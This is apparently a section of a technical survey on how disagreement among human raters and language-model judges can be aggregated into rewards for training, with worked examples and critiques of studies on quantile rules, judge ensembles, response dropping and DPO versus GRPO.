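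| Rule | Share of objectors needed |
|---|---|
| Approval share | no share short of 100% |
| Mean | more than 33% |
| Exponential, b = 1 | more than 9% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | more than 7% |
| 0.01 quantile | more than 1% |
| Lowest rating | one person |

When the reward is the mean rating, a response can win even if almost a third of users find it terrible. This is a serious failure if those users are the targets of an ethnic joke that everyone else finds mildly funny. The cautious rules prevent this by giving a small group something close to a veto.

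The lowest-rating rule also gives a veto to raters who object for bad reasons, so a careless click counts as much as a considered objection. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), researchers with only three raters can't tell a real difference in standards from a mistake, because the dissenter in a 2-1 split may have misread the post.

The lowest rating also depends on the size of the panel. If every rater has a 5% chance of clicking 1 by accident, the chance of at least one accidental 1 is 23% in a panel of five and 64% in a panel of 20. Adding raters therefore makes the lowest rating a worse reward, even though it makes the mean more accurate. A low quantile, such as 0.1, doesn't fall steadily as the panel grows, so it usually protects a minority better.

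Cautious rules also give raters a stronger incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the fifth rater thinks C deserves a 3. Reporting a 1 instead lowers the mean by 0.4, from 3.8 to 3.4, but lowers the mean minus one standard deviation by 1.2, from 3.4 to 2.2.

#### Do cautious rules favor bland answers?

Response A, which every rater found middling, gets the highest reward under all three cautious rules in the first table. A policy trained with these rules could learn to avoid jokes, strong opinions and unusual formats, since some people dislike each of them.

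Rules based on the standard deviation penalize enthusiasm as well as dislike. If a response gets ratings of 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, nobody has rated it lower than A and two people have rated it higher. Its mean is 3.8 and its standard deviation is 0.98, so the rule gives it 2.82, less than A's 3. The exponential rule with b = 1 gives it 3.42 and correctly ranks it above A. A developer who only wants to prevent strong dislike should therefore use the exponential rule or a low quantile.

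It is less clear how much blander the answers become in practice. Zou and colleagues reported higher average human scores, so caution didn't make those answers less satisfying, but an average doesn't show whether the answers became more alike. Bland answers can also divide raters. Raters can disagree even about two refusals, and a short, neutral answer will annoy people who wanted detail.

A developer can use different rules for different criteria. A low quantile of the ratings makes more sense for offensiveness, since a strong objection may indicate real harm. Users lose little when they dislike a joke or a format, so the mean is more suitable for those criteria. The developer can then include the two results in the rubric as separate scores.

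### Giving different users different answers

All these rules select one response for everybody. Suppose, as before, that the two people who gave B a 1 are over 60 and the other three raters are younger. If older users get A and younger users get B, the five raters' scores are 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5. The mean is 3.8, which is higher than the mean for any of the three responses alone, and the lowest score is 3.

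To train such a policy, a developer gives it information about the user along with the prompt, and calculates the reward from the predicted ratings of that user or group. GRPO then compares several responses to the same prompt for the same user. The algorithm still receives one number per response, but that number no longer has to summarize everyone's opinion. A developer can also train a separate model for each set of preferences, but this costs more and leaves less data for each model.

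The difficulty is finding out what a user wants. Gordon and colleagues found that demographic traits only weakly predict a person's ratings. A user's earlier ratings or stated preferences are better evidence, but new users have none, and storing this data creates a profile of the person's opinions.

When a prompt is underspecified, the model can instead ask a clarifying question. In the postgresql example, one question could settle whether the user wants a description or a simulation. But raters who see only the first reply may mark a question as unhelpful, and the policy will then learn to guess. Raters therefore need to rate the whole conversation, including the answer that follows the question.

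Presenting several views in one response works when people disagree about a public question and a reader might want to know the main positions. It works less well for tone, because a response can't be both formal and chatty. It also makes responses longer, which some raters will dislike.

Adapting to the user also works poorly for some kinds of offensiveness. A user who asks for a cruel joke about a neighbor may enjoy it, but the neighbor never rates it. For such requests, a developer still needs a rule that counts the objections of people other than the user.

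## When the disagreeing raters are language models

In rubric-based training, the ratings usually come from language-model judges and can vary in two ways. A single judge can assign probability to several ratings, and different judges can give different ratings. A developer can apply the formulas used for human ratings to either kind of variation, but neither necessarily matches how people would disagree.

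### Uncertainty within one judge

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. When a judge is about to write a rating, these probabilities form a distribution over the scale. Most pipelines keep only the rating the judge writes, which is normally the most probable one (the mode). A developer can instead use all the probabilities to calculate an expected rating:

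expected rating = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Suppose a judge is 55% likely to give one response a 4 and 45% likely to give it a 3. It is 95% likely to give another response a 4 and 5% likely to give it a 5. The mode is 4 for both, but the expected ratings are 3.55 and 4.05.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and the mode of a judge's distribution over judgments, using four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each response separately from 1 to 9, it identified the better response on RewardBench 72.2% of the time with the mode and 79.3% with the mean. For GPT-4o, the figures were 84.0% and 88.0%.

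Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most probable ratings tied on 35% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The mean was right on 69% of those pairs, which accounts for 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.5), or about 6.7 percentage points of the 7.1-point gain. Breaking ties is useful in GRPO, where responses with equal rewards get equal advantages. But the gain doesn't show that the judge's probabilities match the shares of people who would give each rating. The MT-Bench accuracy figures also cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous.

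Asking the judge to write an explanation before rating narrows the distribution of its ratings. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings averaged 10.3% of the scale's range without an explanation and 3.9% with one. Once a judge has written that a response is too long, that sentence largely determines the rating. The remaining spread reflects only the uncertainty left after that one explanation and omits how the rating might have differed after another. When Llama explained its ratings, its accuracy using the mean of the distribution fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

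Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious rule, which subtracts a measure of how far the distribution extends below its mean. This raised accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama and from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o. These small gains come from allowing for the judge's mistakes, not from protecting people who would dislike a response.

### One rubric, five judges

Judges can also disagree with each other, and the choice of judge affects what a policy learns. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five judges. They used the medical prompts and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues and had each judge give a single rating based on the whole rubric. Each GRPO run lasted 100 steps and used 6,400 responses, eight per prompt. GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench.

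| Training judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

The gap between the best and worst judges is 0.043, slightly more than the improvement that the worst judge brought over no training.

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini had an advantage here because GPT-4o-mini also graded the test. When Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, grade the same answers, that policy's score fell to 0.308. The DeepSeek policy's score hardly changed, at 0.332.

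Judges can also share a bias, which averaging can't remove. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training, they averaged 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 4,260 with DeepSeek. If both judges overrate long answers, they won't disagree enough to reveal it. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, penalizing length cut the average to 1,815 characters and raised the score on this subset from 0.296 to 0.314.

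### Combining two judges

Liu and colleagues then trained with pairs of judges. The simplest reward was the plain mean of the two ratings. For judges whose token probabilities were available, they also weighted each judge by its confidence. Let E be a judge's expected rating and pₖ the probability it gives to rating k:

variance = p₁(1 − E)² + p₂(2 − E)² + … + p₅(5 − E)²

confidence c = 1 / (1 + variance)

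reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5 × (c₁ + c₂))

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, so its variance is 0 and its confidence is 1. Another splits its probability equally between 1 and 5, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 4 and its confidence is 0.2. The weighted rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2, or about 3.83, compared with a plain mean of 3.5. Dividing the weighted rating by 5 gives a reward of 0.77.

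This formula treats a wide spread in a judge's probabilities as a sign that its rating is unreliable. If the probabilities matched the divided human ratings of response B, their variance would be 3.2 and the judge's confidence would be 0.24. A judge that represented human disagreement accurately would therefore have the least influence on the most contested responses.

#### Dropping responses that divide the judges

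Liu and colleagues also excluded a response from the update when the judges' ratings were too far apart:

disagreement = (higher rating − lower rating) / (number of points on the scale − 1)

If the disagreement is above a threshold τ, the pipeline replaces the response's reward with the mean reward of the responses it keeps for that prompt. This makes the response's reward equal to the group mean, so its advantage is zero and it has no direct effect on the policy.

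Here is an example with four responses, a threshold of 0.30 and equally confident judges:

| Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Disagreement | Reward | Advantage | Reward after dropping | Advantage after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | −1.50 | 0.40 | −1.41 |
| 4.6 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0 |

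If the last response were kept, training would make it slightly more likely, although one judge rated it poor. Dropping it removes it from the update and slightly changes the other responses' advantages, because the group's mean and standard deviation change.

#### Results on HealthBench

Gemini doesn't provide token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues used different pairs of judges for the two kinds of reward.

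| Judges | Reward | Without dropping | With dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain mean | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted | 0.330 | 0.364 |

The plain mean did better than Gemini alone (0.296) but worse than DeepSeek alone (0.338). Confidence weighting without dropping did slightly worse than either of its judges alone. Only the versions with dropping beat the best single judge, by at most 0.025.

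Liu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' different strengths. DeepSeek was the best single judge on four of HealthBench's seven themes, including communication and emergency referrals, and GPT-4o-mini was best on the other three. The policy trained with both, using confidence weighting and dropping, did best on all seven. Together, the two judges cost $4.46 per training run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o. The policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge scored 0.335.

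The contribution of the confidence weights is less clear. With the same two judges and the same dropping, replacing whole-number ratings with the confidence-weighted reward raised the score from 0.295 to 0.364. Liu and colleagues credit the weights, but the new reward also uses expected ratings instead of whole numbers. The weights are often nearly equal. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's average standard deviation corresponds to 0.41 points on a five-point scale, which gives a confidence of 0.86. Paired with a completely certain judge, GPT-4o would still have 46% of the weight.

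### How much of the gain could be chance

Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek, testing each policy on the subset of 1,000 prompts:

| Threshold | Responses dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |

They conclude that a threshold of 0.30 removes fundamental disagreements without losing too much training data. But the result at a threshold of 0.35 was 0.041 lower than the result without dropping, even though that threshold drops only 2% of responses and the two results should be close.

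The rating scale gives another reason to suspect chance. These judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so the published formula converts a 2-point gap to a disagreement of 0.22 and a 3-point gap to 0.33. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 should therefore drop the same responses, those with a gap of 3 points or more. Yet the two runs scored 0.301 and 0.330. Unless the code differs from the formula, that difference of 0.029 is due to chance, and it is larger than the best ensemble's lead over the best single judge.

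Liu and colleagues calculated the 95% confidence intervals for HealthBench by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals show how a score might change with other prompts but not how it might change with another training run.

A threshold of 0.30 also scored best in a second set of runs, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. On half of HealthBench, the scores were 0.331 without dropping, 0.235 at a threshold of 0.25, 0.365 at 0.30 and 0.337 at 0.35. The policy trained with 0.30 then scored 0.362 on the other half. This rules out the possibility that 0.30 only happened to suit the first half's prompts, but the training run may still have been lucky, since both scores come from the same policy. The two sets of runs had three thresholds in common, so they would agree on the best one about a third of the time even if the threshold made no difference.

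The results for other weighting formulas are similarly hard to explain without chance. When Liu and colleagues weighted each judge by the probability of its most likely rating, the score on the subset fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. But this formula and the original often give similar rewards. If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is 60% likely to give a 3 and 40% likely to give a 4, the original formula gives a combined rating of 3.73 and the alternative gives 3.78.

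When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the answers, the best ensemble kept most of its lead over DeepSeek alone, scoring 0.355 to DeepSeek's 0.332. The plain mean with dropping fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek alone. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the only source of reward and used DeepSeek just to decide which responses to drop. This policy scored 0.342, compared with 0.339 for GPT-4o-mini without dropping, which suggests that dropping alone adds little.

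On GPQA-Diamond, the policy trained with the best ensemble answered 41.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 40.6% for the policy trained with the best single judge. The difference is less than one of the 99 test questions. Liu and colleagues trained five copies of each policy for this test and report that the difference isn't statistically significant.

All of these experiments trained the same small model, with 4 billion parameters, on medicine and science. They don't show whether dropping helps with tone or offensiveness, where disagreement is less likely to mean that one judge is wrong.

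### What dropping can remove

Even in medicine and science, a response that divides the judges may be among the most useful for training the policy. Liu and colleagues examined dropped responses from further runs with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric's essential items included a clear statement that doctors should not. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96.

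DeepSeek's rating was correct under the rubric, but the pipeline dropped the response, so the policy received no penalty for it. If the reward had been the lower of the two ratings, the response would probably have received a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping such responses could exclude cases where only one judge correctly identifies a safety problem.

Most of the dropped responses reflect a difference in strictness between the judges. Across four such runs, the rule dropped 25.35% of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those cases. GRPO cancels a constant difference in strictness when the reward is a plain mean, but the difference can do a lot of harm when the pipeline drops responses. Suppose one judge rates three responses 2, 2.5 and 3, and the other rates them 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3. The judges rank the responses identically, but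 their ratings of each one differ by 1.3 points, a disagreement of 0.325. A threshold of 0.30 would drop all three, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

A developer could avoid this by subtracting each judge's average rating for the group before measuring disagreement. The three gaps would then be zero. In the bone marrow example, a large gap would remain only if GPT-4o-mini had been much more generous to that response than to the others.

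Combining judges also can't fix a failure they share. On 132 HealthBench prompts that describe a real emergency, all seven trained policies that Liu and colleagues compared scored lower than the untrained model. The policy trained with the best ensemble scored 0.034 lower, a larger drop than the 0.011 for the policy trained with DeepSeek as the only judge.

### Judges on pairs that divide people

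Disagreement between language-model judges is a separate question from disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues had a language-model judge compare responses from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and counted how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Human raters | Judge picked a winner, MultiPref | Judge picked a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
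| Most saw a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences in both directions | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge declared more ties when people saw the responses as equal, but it picked a winner about as often when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. Picking a winner can be reasonable, since three of four raters may have preferred that response. A tie would misrepresent a split, because it suggests that the raters were indifferent. But a reward based on these verdicts doesn't distinguish a contested win from a unanimous one.

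The judge also tended to favor certain kinds of response. When human raters disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Between two refusals, it usually preferred one that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help over a plain statement that the model couldn't comply.

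On underspecified prompts, responses that asked what the user meant also scored lower, averaging 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several interpretations. Among the WildBench prompts that looked most contested, a clarifying question lost in five of six cases, and the complying response beat the refusal every time. A policy trained with such a judge, or with several that share its preferences, would learn to comply and to avoid asking questions, even on prompts where many people would prefer a refusal or a question.

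#### Scores for contested responses

Judges may also be less accurate about the average opinion when people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. They compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judges. The language models' scores measured how predictable each response was to the model. The correlations were substantially lower for the responses that people disagreed about most, and for responses with similar average ratings.

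Part of this drop would occur even if the models were equally accurate on all responses. A response that gets many 1s and many 5s has an average near the middle of the scale, so the averages of contested responses tend to be close together. Suppose a judge's errors always have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The correlation is 0.71 if the human averages also have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.45 if theirs is 0.25. Comparing the average error in points for each group of responses would be fairer.

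Jiang and colleagues also found that different models write very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. They warn that a group of models may not be truly diverse if their training overlaps. They studied writing rather than rating, but their findings are a reason not to treat a panel of model judges as a sample of independent people.

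### Asking a model how people would split

A developer can ask a model to predict human disagreement instead of inferring it from a judge's own uncertainty. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* with models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The tests covered helpfulness preferences from HelpSteer2, hate speech from the Gab Hate Corpus and emotions from GoEmotions.

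The models either estimated the percentage of people who would choose a label or named the most likely label ten times, in which case the prediction was the share of the ten answers that named each label. Stating a percentage matched human disagreement better in over 90% of comparisons. This makes sense because a model that correctly expects 60% of people to say "yes" may name "yes" all ten times, making the prediction 100%. Repeatedly asking the same judge for the most likely label is therefore a poor way to estimate how people would split.

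The effect of reasoning depended on how the model had learned to reason. Ordinary chat models, trained on human preferences, predicted the split on contested items better in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned first. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, beat the chat models on contested items in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples where the two kinds of model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning models predicted as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account.

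Wang and colleagues found that explanations often make a judge less accurate, which doesn't conflict with Ni and colleagues' result. Wang and colleagues had judges explain their own ratings, which narrowed the distribution of those ratings. Ni and colleagues asked models about other people's ratings, so the models could use the reasoning to consider several views.

Even the best predictions of disagreement about helpfulness were weak. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 items, the highest correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in disagreement. On contested items, the best language model's estimate of how people split was off by 18 percentage points on average. The minority on each of these items was at least a third of the people, so always answering 50% would have been off by less than 17 points.

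Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models on thousands of human labels. One of them was off by only 9.4 points when predicting the share on contested HelpSteer2 items. It may have predicted nearly even splits for most items, since its predicted variance on random items was almost unrelated to the actual variance (a correlation of 0.003). Human labels were more clearly useful for hate speech, where a small model reached a correlation of 0.554, compared with 0.461 for the best language model.

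#### Training a judge on shares

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability that a person would prefer response B to response A. One method was to imitate the share of ten votes on each pair. The other needed only one vote per pair and used reinforcement learning with the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the judge's stated probability, and y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. As with squared error on ratings, the best prediction is the average of the votes, here the share of voters who chose B. If 70% of voters prefer B, a judge that states 0.7 receives an average reward of 0.79, while one that states 1 receives only 0.70. A judge can therefore learn about disagreement from one vote per pair, as long as it sees many similar pairs.

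Li and colleagues gave both methods 50,000 votes. With Gemma-2-9B, reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for imitating the vote shares on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. This suggests that covering more pairs is better than collecting more votes per pair, although the training methods also differed. The trained judge's verdicts stayed the same 89% of the time when the order of the responses was swapped, compared with 80% for the same model's original token probabilities.

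Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, achieved most of the gain in accuracy. It adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme, and it reduced the error of the original token probabilities from 0.116 to 0.084 without retraining the judge.

The larger problem is that the votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash answering as randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned how one model simulates different people's votes. Li and colleagues tested their judges on human data, where Gemma agreed with the majority of three people 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. But that test doesn't measure whether the judges' predicted percentages match how people's votes split.

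### Checking a judge when several ratings are acceptable

Developers usually check how often a judge agrees with human ratings before using it. This check can be misleading when a person would accept more than one rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares human ratings collected by forced choice, where a rater selects one option, with response sets, where a rater selects every option they consider reasonable.

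Suppose 100 people judge whether each of two jokes is offensive. For the first joke, everybody thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers. For the second, 50 people accept only "yes" and 50 accept only "no". If a forced choice splits people evenly on the first joke, both jokes get 50 votes for each answer, but response sets would show the difference.

If the judge answers "yes" for both jokes, it agrees with 50% of the forced choices on each. But everyone would accept its answer for the first joke, and half would reject its answer for the second. Adding a "maybe" option also solves the problem if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

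## Experiments that train on averaged, majority and unaggregated ratings

The most direct test of whether averaging loses anything useful is to combine one set of human ratings in several ways and train the same models on each version. Ali and colleagues did this with their American and German ratings, which varied for 85.3% of responses.

### The ratings and who gave them

Ali and colleagues used only prompts about gender, taken from collections on social bias, harmful requests and attempts to provoke chatbots. A model without safety filtering answered them under five conditions: with no instruction, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. The researchers selected 1,761 of the 37,884 answers. Each of 1,095 participants rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This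 produced 27,375 ratings, 5,475 per criterion.

Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating on every criterion. So carelessness probably explains less of the remaining disagreement than it would in unfiltered crowd ratings.

Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds. If 30% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 26% of men would agree. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants. People in their fifties gave lower ratings for helpfulness.

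These group differences explain only a small part of the disagreement, because people in the same group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within six groups using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants.

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'.

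Conservative and Black participants gave the responses higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models trained on liberal and White participants' ratings scored higher on it. This can happen because DPO, the training method, uses only which response in a pair has the better rating, so rating everything generously doesn't make the model more emotionally aware. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, so the result may mean only that liberal and White participants ranked responses more like GPT-4o-mini did.

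### Five versions of the same ratings

For the main comparison, Ali and colleagues made five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers pooled the changes in score relative to the untrained models.

| Training set | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
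|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's label | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full agreement only | about 260 | −0.039 |

The 260 is an estimate, based on raters agreeing completely about roughly 15% of responses.

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). They conclude that developers should treat disagreement as a meaningful signal, not as noise. But averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting did, even though a rounded average doesn't record whether raters disagreed. Averaging thus achieved about 85% of the improvement over majority voting that keeping all ratings did (0.071 of 0.084). Ali and colleagues also describe the results of the two methods as comparable.

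The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than against averaging. Voting works badly with three raters and a five-point scale. When all three raters give different scores, no score has a majority, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. The result is then one randomly chosen rater's label, which may be why the two methods had similar results.

Another of their experiments suggests that voting loses a lot of information. When they kept every rating but reduced the scale to agree or disagree, leaving out neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198. That is a larger reduction than with a majority vote on the full five-point scale, even though two-point ratings are much cruder. With all ratings on a three-point scale, toxicity fell by 0.225.

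Averages may have done so well partly because a model trained with squared error learns the same thing from individual ratings as from their exact means. DPO uses a different loss and the averages were rounded, so the equivalence could hold only approximately here. Averaging also reduces noise from raters' errors.

### How ratings became training pairs

DPO trains on pairs of responses, and Ali and colleagues chose the preferred response in each pair by comparing ratings on the criterion. They don't report how many pairs each training set contained, so the differences in toxicity could be partly due to differences in the amount of training data.

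Most pairs probably combined ratings from different people. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random from the 1,761. Even if all five versions of every prompt had been in that pool, only about 2% of participants would have rated two responses to the same prompt. One response in a pair could therefore score higher just because its rater was more lenient. Averaging over three raters reduces this problem, but using one rater's label does not.

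Rounding and voting can also turn a real difference into a tie. Suppose three raters give response X toxicity ratings of 1, 2 and 2, and three others give response Y ratings of 2, 2 and 3:

| Method | Label for X | Label for Y | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 1.67 | 2.33 | 1, favoring X |
| Rounded average | 2 | 2 | none |
| Majority vote | 2 | 2 | none |
| Every rating of X against every rating of Y | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 5 favoring X, 4 ties |

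If Ali and colleagues formed pairs in this way, keeping all ratings would give X five pairs, while the rounded average would give it none. Part of the small advantage of keeping all ratings could then come from avoiding rounding. An exact average would also have ranked X as less toxic, but they didn't test one.

Raters often prefer one of two responses that have the same score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had people score two responses separately and then choose between them. When the helpfulness scores were equal, the combined choices still favored one response 45.5% of the time. Bradley-Terry models also performed worse when trained on preferences derived from scores than when trained on preferences that raters stated directly.

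The biggest problem with the full-agreement set is its small size. Raters must agree completely about both responses in a pair, which leaves only about 2% (0.15 × 0.15) of the possible pairs. A small random sample of all the ratings might have done just as badly. To test whether agreement itself makes training data worse, the researchers would have had to compare sets of the same size.

Data volume is a less convincing explanation for the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both start with one label for each of the 1,761 responses. They could still produce different numbers of ties, but averaging didn't triple the number of labels the way keeping every rating did.

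#### What DPO learns from conflicting pairs

When a training set includes every rating, some pairs may favor response X and others response Y. DPO minimizes the same kind of loss as a Bradley-Terry model, but uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a separate reward. Keeping all the ratings therefore works like a soft label, and when raters disagree, it pushes the policy less strongly toward either response than a single pair based on average ratings would.

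The tests couldn't detect much of that difference, because Ali and colleagues had the models always give their most probable answer. If a model was 60% likely to give one answer and 40% likely to give another, the tests would show only the first. A model that had learned to divide its answers between two groups of users would look the same as one that served only the larger group.

### What lower toxicity doesn't measure

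To validate GPT-4o-mini's scores, the researchers had two human experts assess 50 responses, and the experts agreed with the scores 85% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o-mini recognizes clear cases of rudeness or threats, but little evidence about whether it represents the participants, who agreed only moderately among themselves.

A single toxicity score also favors training data that estimate the average opinion well. Suppose 70% of participants find a joke harmless and 30% find it insulting. If GPT-4o-mini rates the joke harmless, a model can score well while still insulting the 30%. To test whether keeping disagreement in the training data protects those people, researchers would have to show the trained models' answers to raters who had dissented and compare their ratings across the five training sets.

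The choice of models limits how far the results apply. Developers had modified all seven to remove safety behavior, so there was plenty of toxicity for training to reduce. An ordinary chatbot that already avoids insults might change much less, and the differences between training sets might also be smaller. The supplement gives one result per model for each training set. Using seven models offers some protection against a lucky run, but repeated runs would provide stronger evidence.

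Ali and colleagues also checked whether training affected general knowledge, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy rose by 0.1 points with all ratings and fell by 0.3 with averages, 0.6 with one rater's label, 1.0 with majority vote and 1.1 with full agreement. This is almost the same order as for toxicity, but one model, Qwen3-14B, accounts for most of the differences. Without that model, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points with every method, so there is no sign that the way ratings are combined affects general knowledge.

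### DPO and GRPO

The five-way comparison used only DPO. In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept every rating and used either DPO or GRPO to train models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. For GRPO, they converted the five possible answers to whether a response was toxic into rewards of 1 (for "strongly disagree"), 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

| Method | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
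|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO did much better than GRPO in this experiment. DPO can learn directly from the responses that participants rated, while GRPO has the policy write new responses that they hadn't rated. GRPO may have done worse because the old ratings carried over poorly to the new responses, rather than because of a general weakness in the method. The experiment also can't show whether averaging or voting would have changed the GRPO result, because both methods used unaggregated ratings.

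Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either every rater's label or the majority label. The models trained on all labels were about as accurate as those trained on majority labels, but less confident. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the average probability assigned to the model's preferred response was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all labels. On pairs that most raters considered a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58.

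In the Bradley-Terry formula, probabilities of 0.79 and 0.67 correspond to reward gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7, and probabilities of 0.66 and 0.58 to gaps of about 0.7 and 0.3. Training on all labels therefore cut both gaps roughly in half. If it halved every gap in a group of responses, GRPO would cancel the change when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so keeping every label would not affect the policy's training. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy, so this remains a prediction.

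### Filtering by agreement

Developers can also leave contested examples out of the training data. The first release of HelpSteer2 excluded prompts whose helpfulness scores were too far apart. Wang, Dong and colleagues had concluded from early experiments that agreement between raters was crucial for training, and they worried that noisy ratings would make it harder for the model to learn what deserves a high score.

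Their quality control also removed ratings from annotators who consistently disagreed with others. This can exclude people with stable tastes that differ from the majority's, as well as people who click at random.

#### What happens to the other criteria

The final filter looked only at helpfulness, so it affected the five criteria unequally. Wang, Dong and colleagues report agreement (weighted Cohen's kappa) before and after this step:

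| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.536 | 0.548 |

Agreement on correctness improved almost as much as agreement on helpfulness because the two scores are closely correlated (0.94 in the finished dataset). Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, and agreement on it hardly changed. A reward model trained on all five criteria therefore learns from filtered helpfulness scores and largely unfiltered verbosity scores. Agreement on coherence is low partly because kappa tends to be low when nearly every response gets a similar score, and coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4.

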